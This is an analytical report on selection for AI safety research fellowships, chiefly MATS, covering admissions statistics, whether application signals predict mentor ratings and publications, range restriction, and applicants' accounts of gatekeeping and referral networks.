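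The composite summarizes what applicants submitted about themselves, so it is mostly what Burdett called sorting. Some streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. This is closer to testing because it can reveal something the CV doesn't. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found almost no relationship between test scores and composites among the 393 people who took the test. Streams ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. They also ranked only 12% of the 24 people whom MATS marked as having cheated with AI tools, although those people had scored as well as people in the top grade.

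The test predicted rankings about as well as the composite did, and the two together did slightly better. That could be due to chance in a group this size, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. MATS has kept using tests in its later admissions rounds. Its current application includes a 20-minute reasoning test, and MATS says the coding assessment for people who get further in the empirical track takes three to five hours.

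### What goes with being ranked

Several things that applicants brought with them went with a much better chance of being ranked:

| Applicants in summer 2026 | Number | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference from an AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% |
| Without one | 1,953 | 7.2% |
| Applied to MATS before | 567 | 15.2% |
| Applying for the first time | 1,633 | 6.2% |
| Closest to MATS's ordering of AI risks (top fifth) | 423 | 15.1% |
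| Furthest from it (bottom fifth) | 449 | 3.8% |

These are simple comparisons between groups, so they don't show what caused the difference. Someone with a safety reference has probably also done safety research, which would raise their composite score even without the reference.

Applicants could name up to two referees, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI model to sort the referees by type of employer. People with a referee at an AI safety organization made up 11% of applicants but 26% of those ranked. No other type of reference made as much difference. Streams ranked 11.3% of people with a referee in academic machine learning and 12.2% of those with one in government or a policy organization. The commentary describes government references as a disadvantage, but the table shows a lower rate, 8.3%, for everyone else. The clearest disadvantage was having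 a referee from an ordinary company outside AI; streams ranked only 4.4% of those applicants.

A referee's employer may be in a different field from the work the applicant did there. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to several fellowships, named the manager of a red-teaming internship at an insurance company as a referee. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and safety organizations do a great deal of it. Sorting referees by employer would probably still have counted this manager as coming from other industry.

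The mentors who pick fellows seem to value a colleague's endorsement as much as the employers MATS interviewed do. A newcomer who already has a reference from someone in the field is therefore likely to benefit both when applying for a fellowship and when looking for a job. But a safety reference is not required, since 140 of the 189 ranked applicants didn't have one.

Being known to a mentor personally seems to have helped even more. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 applicants whom a mentor with a separate selection process had already trained. Fourteen had composite scores too low to advance normally, but eight of those 14 were ranked anyway, presumably through the mentor's own process. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants whose composites were too low and who had no special route. The mentor may have seen ability that the composite didn't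 measure or may have preferred familiar people, and these numbers are consistent with both.

Another 14 people advanced despite their composite scores because their coding scores were in the top tenth, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. So the composite misses some people mentors want.

Previous rejection doesn't seem to count against applicants. People who had applied before were ranked 2.4 times as often as first-timers and made up almost half of everyone ranked. Some of this is probably because weaker applicants give up after one attempt. A table in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* suggests that streams favor returners, although the text attributes most of the gap to earlier stages and concludes that streams don't see the two groups very differently. Among empirical applicants who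 reached the streams, 25.9% of returners were ranked, compared with 14.6% of first-timers, even though their average composites were nearly the same, at 2.51 and 2.44. Streams evidently liked something about returners that the composite didn't capture. Returners may have spent the time between applications on a project or met some of the mentors.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of safety activity each applicant ticked on the form, such as courses, research programs and work for an organization. This count predicted ranking barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.525. The length of an applicant's involvement predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 people whose answers the software could read. Completing one introductory program after another is therefore probably a poor way to get into MATS.

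A weekend course and a six-month research project count equally in this total, so one good project might still help a great deal. MATS could have checked this by comparing applicants who had completed particular programs, but a fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions about courses with those about research programs, which made most of the answers unreliable. We therefore can't tell from the records whether completing SPAR or AI Safety Camp improves an applicant's chances.

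The applicants' views on AI risk mattered more. MATS asked them to put a set of risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched MATS's own ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of the fifth of applicants who agreed least, and the share rose with each fifth to 15.1% of those who agreed most. The score's AUC was 0.646 for all applicants and 0.612 for empirical applicants who had reached the streams.

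MATS says it wants people who are committed to reducing catastrophic risk and already know the main arguments about it. Donors fund the program for that purpose, so it makes sense for MATS to consider motivation. But scoring applicants by agreement can't distinguish someone who has never thought about AI risk from someone who has thought hard about it and reached another conclusion. An applicant could also score well by learning the field's usual order of priorities without being convinced by it. The pattern fits Collins's account of closure, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who have read more about AI safety make better candidates for safety research.

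Applicants whose answers were flagged as AI-written tended to do worse. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one written answer from 37% of the applicants checked. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their risk ordering was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation was classified as entirely human. Detectors make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English, so relying on them could disadvantage some applicants who aren't native speakers. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now bars applicants from using a language model for any part of the application unless a form or test allows it, and warns that they may be disqualified if they do.

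### Which topics the mentors offer

Streams disagree about what makes a good fellow. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the empirical streams by subject and estimated which skills went with being ranked in each group. Streams in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, strongly favored mathematics and research skills. Streams in control and oversight leaned toward software engineering and soft skills. Those that test models for dangerous capabilities had no strong preference for any of the five skills, and slightly disfavored soft skills. (The commentary says control streams marked people down for mathematics, but the table shows a small positive effect.)

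Individual streams varied even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 streams' rankings of their chosen applicants with the rankings by composite score. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that they were reversed. The correlations ranged from 0.88 to −0.60, with seven below zero. Most of these streams ranked only five to ten people, so chance accounts for some of the spread. Still, a strong applicant for one stream could easily be an ordinary one for another, and someone the whole program rejected may just have chosen the wrong streams.

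An applicant's chances also depend on which topics are on offer, because MATS chooses mentors before it chooses fellows. For winter 2024–25, MATS reported that 87 would-be mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows, while the program expected to take 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the mentors out of ten. MATS generally took those who averaged 7 or more, and some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a range of topics. It calls this a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows.

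| Research area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |

MATS accepted 61% of the mentors in oversight and control but only 29% of those in interpretability. The accepted interpretability mentors took more fellows each, which made up some of the difference. Students who wanted to work on governance competed for only eight places. One reader objected that the figures gave outsiders too little information to judge the advisers. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, and the other two preferred to stay anonymous.

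Garg, who surveyed fellowship projects, has applied for short research jobs for several years and for safety positions in recent months, mostly without success so far. He describes applying as reading one mentor's page after another, and he labeled every project he found by theme. An applicant whose interests lie outside those themes has to change direction or wait for a mentor with similar interests. PhD applicants face the same problem, but universities have many more supervisors working on many more subjects.

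Of the 108 applicants who accepted MATS offers for summer 2026, 40 went to their first-choice stream and 66 to one of their top three. A fellow's project may therefore depend more on which mentor wanted them than on what they most wanted to study.

### Education and gender

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of everyone who completed an application:

| Cohort | Applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
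|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The reported share of applicants at doctoral level fell from 28% to 8% in 2026, but this isn't evidence of a trend because the 2026 figures add up to only 75%. If all the missing applicants belonged at doctoral level, the true share would be 33%. The new form may have worded the options differently. Over the four earlier cohorts, the doctoral share rose and the bachelor's share fell, the opposite of what the commentary reports.

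The table can't show whether a PhD helps someone get into MATS, because it covers only applicants and the analysis doesn't show how often streams ranked people at each level. The 28% of ninth-cohort applicants at doctoral level probably includes people still working on a PhD, so Ryan Kidd's lower figure of about 15% of fellows with a PhD may not mean that a doctorate hurts an applicant's chances. Kidd also said that about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree, while only 2% of applicants are listed as having no college education, which suggests that the table counts unfinished degrees.

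Gender made little difference to who got through, as far as the records show. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the last four cohorts and uses an approximate measure of success for the two earliest:

| Cohort | Men | Men successful | Women | Women successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 377 | 8.2% | 126 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 597 | 7.0% | 228 | 5.3% |
| 9 | 484 | 9.3% | 205 | 10.2% |
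| 10 | 918 | 8.3% | 430 | 7.0% |

Women got in at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Over all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women got in, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among applicants whose gender MATS recorded, the share of women rose from 24% to 31%. But MATS had no recorded gender for 38% of the summer 2026 applicants, and for a larger share in each earlier cohort. If women who expected bias were more likely to leave the question blank, the table would not show how they fared. MATS says its results by race are hard to interpret because the groups are small and many answers are missing.

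The published tables omit applicants' universities and family backgrounds, which are among the most important facts for judging whether MATS excludes able people. Bai and colleagues found that graduates of elite colleges had a large advantage in admission to economics PhD programs, and a model that grades research skills from a CV could easily pick up the same preference. Family background may affect who can afford to take an unpaid project or a low-paid research job, which are common ways to gain directly relevant experience and a referee in the field.

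The tables also omit applicants' countries, so they don't show whether international applicants get in at the same rate as Americans. MATS says that all nationalities are eligible and that roughly half its fellows are international. If four in five applicants came from abroad, international applicants would be getting in at a quarter of the rate of Americans, and if only a third did, they would be getting in at twice the rate. MATS presumably knows which is closer to the truth, because it arranges its fellows' visas and travel.

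## Admissions data compared with later performance

An employer who treats a place at MATS as a sign of ability assumes that the people MATS chose turned out to be good researchers. MATS has compared its application records with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the program and the papers fellows published afterwards. Most of these comparisons cover cohorts 7 to 9, the three before summer 2026. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS did the analysis, so the new central grading remains untested.

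Mentor ratings and publications are both imperfect measures of performance. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission, and MATS averages the four scores into one rating out of ten. Mentors mostly rate people they picked themselves, and each interprets the scale differently. Publications depend less on one person's opinion, but they take time. Only 14% of cohort 9 had a tracked publication when MATS counted, about six months after their program. Whether a fellow publishes also depends on the project the mentor offered, and a fellow who goes on to test models for a government may do excellent work and publish none of it.

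### The coding test

Applicants to cohorts 7 to 9 took a standard industry test from the assessment company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission, using the AUC measure described in the previous section, and with mentors' ratings of the people who got in:

| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with rating |
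|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Test scores predicted admission but not later performance. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and performance was about −0.09, and a true value above about +0.05 would be surprising. The link with admission is partly circular, because reviewers could see the scores when they chose whom to admit. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

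A different coding test in summer 2026 only weakly predicted which applicants the streams ranked. MATS reports an AUC of 0.61 among empirical applicants who had reached the streams.

In summer 2026, Megastream, a MATS stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task that MATS did not help design. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed it. Their results had a correlation of +0.05 with MATS's composite score and +0.15 with its coding test, both small enough to be chance. Megastream made offers to six of the 87. Other streams ranked 29% of the 80 it rejected after the task, so some people who fell short of the AI companies' standard were good enough for another mentor.

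### Range restriction

MATS could compare scores with ratings only for people it had admitted. This can hide a real connection, a problem statisticians call range restriction. If a program admitted only people who scored above 90 out of 100 on a coding test, all its fellows could code, the few points between them would be mostly luck, and their success would depend on other things. Their scores would then predict nothing, even though an applicant who scored 30 might have failed.

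MATS's streams could weigh a weak coding score against strengths elsewhere in the application. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) shows that this trade-off can hide a connection between scores and later performance, even when the admitted group covers nearly the whole range of scores. In its basketball example, height had no significant correlation with points scored or overall contribution to the team among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, whose heights ranged from 5'9" to 7'3". Height helps in basketball, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at something else.

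The same thing can happen in a fellowship. Suppose 400 people apply, and strong coders are no more likely than others to have good research ideas. Good ideas raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and strong coding raises it by 15. The program admits everyone with at least one of these strengths.

| Type of applicant | Number | Chance of success | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coder, good ideas | 100 | 60% | Yes |
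| Strong coder, weak ideas | 100 | 30% | Yes |
| Weak coder, good ideas | 100 | 45% | Yes |
| Weak coder, weak ideas | 100 | 15% | No |

If the program had admitted everybody, 45% of strong coders and 30% of weak ones would have succeeded. Among the 300 it did admit, the success rate is 45% for both groups, because the only weak coders it took were those with good ideas. An analyst who saw only the fellows would conclude that coding skill doesn't matter. But if the program dropped its coding test, admitted everyone with good ideas, and filled the remaining places at random from the other applicants, its overall success rate would fall from 45% to 42.5%.

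If coding skill made no difference, only 30% of the strong coders admitted would succeed, compared with 45% of the weak ones, since half of the strong coders would have got in because of a useless test. Huber and colleagues therefore argue that finding no correlation among admitted students is evidence in favor of a test, because a useless test that counted in admissions should produce a negative correlation. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, choosing the top 20% of 1,000 applicants on the sum of two unrelated scores leaves the scores correlated at −0.71 among the people chosen.

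At MATS, the correlation between coding test scores and later performance was slightly negative in two cohorts and about zero in the third. That could mean the test was useless and streams gave it a little weight in admissions, or that it was mildly useful and they gave it more. Coding test scores also correlated negatively with mission commitment scores (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts), which suggests that streams accepted some less committed people because they coded well.

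MATS calls the finding robust because it appeared in three cohorts. But the streams selected their fellows in every cohort, so any distortion from that selection would recur in all three. MATS could partly avoid the problem by looking up the publications of applicants it rejected.

### The rest of the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers everything MATS had recorded about applicants, including education, coding score and level of experience, plus central review scores for cohorts 8 and 9. Together, these features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7 (57 fellows), 34% in cohort 8 (67 fellows) and 26% in cohort 9 (55 fellows). If ratings typically differ from the average by one point, using the cohort 8 features to predict them would reduce the typical error to about 0.8 points. According to the commentary, applications explain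 less than 25% of the variance, but in the table this is true only of cohort 7.

These figures are probably too high. MATS seems to have used nine features for cohorts 8 and 9, and with so few people, nine random numbers would explain around 15% of the variance. After the usual correction for this, applications explain roughly none of the variance in cohort 7, 23% in cohort 8 and 12% in cohort 9. Range restriction lowers the figures, since applications would presumably explain more if the weakest applicants had also taken part. Differences between strict and lenient mentors also limit how much any application could explain.

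In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained more of the variance in ratings than a language model's count of the skills on each CV did. The human scores explained 16% in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9, and the model's counts explained 5% and 6%, little more than chance. MATS points out that the comparison is unfair to its summer 2026 procedure, in which the model also graded research and technical skills.

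References predicted performance no better. In summer 2026, streams ranked applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization far more often than other applicants. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9 and gives an average mentor rating of 7.65 for the 32 who had such a referee and 7.31 for the rest. In a smaller group of 59 fellows with central review scores, those scores explained 18.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding the reference did not change that figure. The review scores included one for motivation to work on AI safety, which probably captured much of the same information as the reference.

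Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning had lower ratings than the others (7.18 against 7.67). That gap is larger than the one for safety references, but it could easily be luck, since MATS compared several types of referee. It could also reflect another trade-off, if streams accepted some people with impressive academic backgrounds who were weaker in other respects.

### Who publishes afterwards

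Applications seem to predict publication somewhat better. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in cohorts 6 to 9. In cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful feature was the central reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publications, so people who had published before tended to publish again. An employer could learn as much from the list of papers on a CV, without knowing whether the person had been a fellow.

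MATS tested its model on the same fellows it had used to build it, and the smallest cohort had only 21. A model with several features can fit 21 people quite well by luck. The lower ends of the plausible ranges, between 0.54 and 0.59, are barely better than chance. Missing data made the problem worse. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, most fellows in the earlier cohorts lacked at least one piece of information, and MATS filled the gaps with averages.

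Fellows who stayed longer were more likely to have published. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* lists some fellows under numbers such as 6.1 and 8.1, which appear to be extensions. Of those listed under 6.1, 94% had published, compared with 62% of those under 6.0. In cohort 8, the figures were 63% for 8.1 and 48% for 8.0. The extra months may explain the difference, but fellows with a promising paper were also more likely to want an extension and to get one.

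### A comparison with MD-PhD programs

A larger body of evidence comes from American MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to do research and take about eight years. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 alumni of 80 programs who had answered a national survey in 2015. They examined whether facts known at application, such as college grades, admission test scores and years spent between college and the program, predicted later success. Their measures of success included finishing within eight years and going on to work somewhere that does research. Unlike the MATS analysis, theirs built the model on 70% of the alumni and tested it on the other 30%.

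None of the admissions data, alone or combined, predicted any of the outcomes well enough to be useful. Brass and colleagues got the same result when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of alumni by grades or test scores.

A second dataset covered 593 people from two medical schools, the University of Pennsylvania and Albert Einstein College of Medicine. The paper's summary describes them all as graduates, but 70 had withdrawn without completing both degrees. Even the admissions committees' own scores, which took interviews into account, did not predict who would withdraw or how many papers a student would publish. Among the 255 who had finished all their training, the number of papers from the PhD did not predict who ended up in a research workplace. This is a reason for employers to be cautious about judging fellows mainly by how many papers they have published.

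Like MATS's study, this one covers only people whom the programs admitted. Brass and colleagues suggest that the committee scores may have varied too little to predict anything. They also think a student's publications probably depend more on the choice of mentor and project. If so, that choice would matter even more in a ten-week fellowship.

*Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, a study of Vanderbilt University's students, found that the test didn't predict publications or a student's first independent post, but it warns that the result may not hold for scores outside the range the university admitted. In physics, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues defended a similar finding about PhD students in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"*, and argued that such range restriction was not a problem in their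 data.

A credential can be informative even when admissions scores don't distinguish among the people who hold it. MD-PhDs are about 3% of American medical graduates but hold more than half of the main research grants that the National Institutes of Health gives to physicians. A funder could reasonably treat the degree as a good sign and still ignore the holder's admission test score. Similarly, a place at MATS may be good evidence that someone is stronger than the average applicant, while the fellows' applications may give little idea of which one to hire.

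### How far employers can rely on a mentor's word

Employers choosing between fellows mostly ask the mentor. The ratings mentors submit to MATS give some idea of how they judge people, though a mentor may be franker with a colleague.

Mentors seem to form one general impression of a fellow. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many scores, to the four scores mentors gave each fellow. In cohorts 6 to 9, a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variance, compared with about 25% if the scores had been unrelated. Fellows with high marks for skill usually had high marks for mission commitment and safety knowledge too.

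MATS calls the similarity among a mentor's ratings of a fellow a halo effect, in which one good quality colors the mentor's judgment of the others. The qualities could also be related, since committed people may learn faster and able people may read more. Having two mentors score the same fellow separately could help settle the question, particularly if one judged only the research and the other only the fellow's knowledge. In either case, an employer who asks a mentor four separate questions about a fellow may get much the same answer to each.

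The marks are also hard to compare, because an eight could mean mild support from one mentor and enthusiasm from another. After the summer 2023 program, mentors rated how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, and 94% of the ratings were seven or more out of ten. In the online discussion, a reader suspected that the ratings were inflated, because people often use seven or eight to mean "neutral". One mentor replied that they had given sevens and eights to people they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a nine or ten unless it was obviously justified.

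It is difficult to tell whether MATS is choosing better fellows than it used to. Average ratings changed little across cohorts 6 to 9, at 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52, even though cohort 9 was the first with a partly central review. About 40% of cohort 9 were rated eight or higher, up from 25% in cohort 8, a larger increase than chance would usually produce, but MATS sees no clear improvement. Mentors probably judge fellows against others they have supervised, so the average could stay level even if fellows improved. It could also rise because mentors became more lenient.

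Mentors' ratings of fellows agree only slightly with reviewers' grades for the same fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 between the two in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and almost no correlation between the grades and later publication. The mentors may still be right, because they judged ten weeks of work rather than a written plan. A better test would be whether fellows with higher ratings later did better work.

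Until someone publishes that comparison, employers can learn more from mentors by asking narrower questions. In the winter 2023–24 program, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. Those answers distinguish between fellows much better than the general marks from the summer before. A hiring manager who has already worked with one of a mentor's fellows could also ask the mentor how the new fellow compares with that one, which avoids the problem that some mentors mark more strictly than others.

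## First-hand accounts and the argument over gatekeeping

MATS's records show whom it rejected, but not how those people reacted or what they did next. Applicants to several fellowships have described their experiences, mostly in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where alumni, organizers and hiring managers have replied. These accounts show how people experience the system and what they believe held them back, but not how common each experience is, because the writers volunteered them.

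Forum posts probably overstate discontent in some ways and understate it in others. Angry applicants have more reason to write than contented ones, but most people who gave up altogether have left the forums. Others hold back criticism. One job-seeker told the interviewers for *New talent is coming to AI safety* that they avoided giving organizations honest feedback because the same organizations also act as references. The most detailed complaint, a 2026 essay called *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, is by a product designer who used a pseudonym so that readers couldn't identify the organizations she criticizes, which also means nobody can ask them for their side.

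Applicants also rarely learn why they failed, and may guess wrong. yeedrag, who logged applications to seven programs, received an email saying that SPAR had rejected them from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then wrote to ask about the result and were surprised by it. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and SPAR's organizers gave yeedrag a place. If the mentors hadn't written, yeedrag would probably have taken the rejection to mean they weren't good enough.

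### A ladder of programs

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run SPAR and the Astra Fellowship, described a "well-worn trajectory" for researchers that starts with a BlueDot course, continues through ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and leads to a junior and then a senior research post. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* sorts the programs into levels and warns readers that they will probably need several part-time fellowships in a row. It puts the chance of getting into MATS at about 5%, and into SPAR in autumn 2025 at about 20% for people who applied to three to five projects.

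Critics object that programs now require experience that easier programs were supposed to provide, and that even the easier ones reject people. The pseudonymous designer had already completed a hackathon and a fellowship and built a product when she applied for a basic technical course in AI safety. The organizers rejected her and suggested their course for people without a technical background. She applied to that one, and they rejected her two days later.

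Most fellows don't seem to have followed this sequence, though, since seven in eight of the people in Christopher Clay's dataset listed no earlier fellowship. The sequence is closer to advice than to a rule, but someone who believes that SPAR is compulsory may still spend a year trying to get in. According to the *Roadmap*, the main goal of the part-time fellowships is a first strong research result, which a person could in principle produce elsewhere.

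### Acquaintance and vocabulary

The designer's main complaint is that getting into AI safety programs depends on having enough acquaintances who will vouch for you. One organization rejected her from its programs three times in nine months. A friend then showed her the organization's fundraising material, which featured a product she had designed and built without its help. Later, one of its leaders asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer for a project it supported. Another program rejected her, then reversed its decision when she asked for feedback, and explained neither choice. Meanwhile, she saw the same people appear as fellows, then facilitators, then founders.

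She also thinks that relying on referrals favors men, because people tend to refer others of their own gender. One organization that rejected her listed 12 fellows, two of them women, and another listed 31 technical employees, also with two women. She compares these figures with the effective altruism community, which is 29% women. If 29% of the candidates were women and selection ignored gender, a group of 12 fellows would include two women or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the first figure is weak evidence of bias. A group of 31 would include two or fewer well under 1% of the time, but this could be because fewer women applied for those jobs. At MATS, women got in at almost the same rate as men.

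An open letter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar argument about race. According to the letter, grants and fellowships depend on warm introductions, which few Black applicants have, and the field then mistakes the absence of Black people for a lack of interest. The letter asks readers to look at the last ten fellowship cohorts and see who is missing. Programs could check this easily if they recorded race for most applicants, but MATS's records have too many gaps.

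Other accounts concern vocabulary and background. Someone with more than 20 years in public health commented on *New talent is coming to AI safety* that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid for the field. The commenter found this strange, since public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information. Aleksei Khvostov wrote in another comment that much AI safety material assumes familiarity with effective altruism, LessWrong, and British or American career norms. He thought many capable people didn't know how to present their experience in a way these organizations would accept as proof. One job-seeker in *New talent is coming to AI safety* tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about shared values or competence. If that works, judging applicants by their vocabulary favors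 people who have learned the right words over capable people who haven't.

Outsiders do get through, since most of the applicants whom streams ranked in MATS's summer 2026 records had no referee at a safety organization. Astra and ERA also made offers to yeedrag, who had no such referee. But a reference from inside the field helps, and it is much easier to get for people who already know somebody there.

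### Research fellowships as a filter for other jobs

Clay described a different problem in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. After completing a selective fellowship for school-leavers, he spent six months applying to others without success. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each of the three accepted 2% of applicants or fewer.

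Clay argued that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment to AI safety, so its alumni have an advantage even for jobs in management, advocacy or operations. He imagined two candidates for a senior management post. Applicant A wanted to be a researcher, did MATS and was later promoted to research manager. Applicant B has an MBA from a competitive school, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought many employers would consider A more committed even if B had started a local AI safety group, although A had only taken a normal step in a research career.

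The field then loses people whose best skill isn't research. Clay suggested that someone at the 94th percentile of research ability, who would probably not get a fellowship, could well be at the 99th percentile for government or advocacy work.

Kairos and Constellation found a similar imbalance in 2026. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and about seven programs for everyone else, which would produce around 300. They also reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements, which include knowing the field well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, concludes that generalists who can't get into a research fellowship have their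 best chance through personal connections.

The best reply to Clay came from a commenter who had done a lot of hiring and would choose Applicant A. This manager said they could train a technical person to manage people adequately, and had done so, but couldn't give B enough technical understanding to decide which research mattered. They also set a low bar for shared values and had hired several people who looked less committed than either candidate. A former civil servant agreed. They had taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization, and all of the staff had dropped out.

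But the manager conceded that MATS fellows do have an advantage, because "we understand what MATS is, and what excellence at it looks like". The manager thought their organization might easily have passed over two or three of the four unusual people they had hired if whoever read the résumés hadn't noticed what made them stand out. This is direct testimony that the MATS name helps in screening, and the manager, who was arguing against Clay, had no reason to exaggerate it.

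The fellowship filter is stronger for some jobs than for others. Governance employers told MATS that they valued government experience far more than a policy project done in isolation. A research fellowship probably distorts hiring most for roles such as program manager or chief of staff, where the employer has no other familiar sign of competence.

Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage by creating the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists that first ran in summer 2026. Residents propose and carry out a project, such as a conference or a recruitment system for small organizations. The organizers list "credentialing" among the program's purposes and hope to place most job-seeking residents within a year. The program could help people who would otherwise be unknown, but it also gives somebody like Applicant B another competitive program to get into.

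### What mentors select for

Another group of critics thinks the fellowships choose people who are immediately useful to mentors over original thinkers and future founders. Ryan Kidd of MATS shares part of this worry. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that researchers have higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than people who start organizations, so able founders become researchers instead. He blamed the field as a whole and its donors, while some commenters blamed MATS.

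One critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, wrote that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. They claimed that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence by the end of the program. In their view, MATS had become a hiring pipeline for organizations that want machine-learning skills and that pressure it heavily to produce "line-worker talent".

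Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had risen consistently. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection. The ratings don't resolve the dispute either, because MATS later found that the averages had barely changed across cohorts 6 to 9.

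Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly. The later cohort had fewer people who impressed them, but also fewer very weak ones. Some fellows they met had hardly thought about existential risk, but most were seriously concerned about it.

Kidd accepted that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, but he considered this a good thing. Employers at the time mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly, and MATS was supplying them.

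Another commenter accused MATS of dropping almost all the mentors who worked on the hardest problems in alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, who both had a lot of support from another program, and that one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. The commenter admitted not knowing the details and called MATS "the most impressively well-run organisation that I've encountered". They still thought Kidd was responsible for MATS's research priorities and shouldn't leave them to a committee.

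One MATS mentor spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking. It produced nothing more recognizable than some blog posts, but the mentor believed it had helped them think more deeply afterwards. By comparison, most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session seemed shallow to them. The mentor blamed incentives, saying that fellows' careers benefit most from a project that other people can easily recognize, even if their mentor wants them to think carefully. For their latest cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to sit and think. An applicant with no PhD and no coding skills replied that it had been very hard to find mentors who offered this.

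If the mentor is right, the fellowship's success at getting people jobs is part of the problem, because fellows who expect employers to spend only a minute on their CVs have good reason to choose projects that can be understood that quickly.

Founders seem to have suffered less, since MATS reports that a tenth of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations. A commenter on Kidd's post doubted that newcomers should found organizations. They argued that most people should gain experience in the field first, because founders must constantly judge which work matters, with no mentor to defer to and little feedback when they are wrong. The commenter struggled to think of successful organizations without a highly experienced co-founder, and a reader responded by asking whether Apollo Research had had one.

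### Time spent applying

yeedrag's log shows what a season of applications costs someone who is good at them:

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Place, after an initial rejection |
| MATS | 22 | Work test, no offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview |
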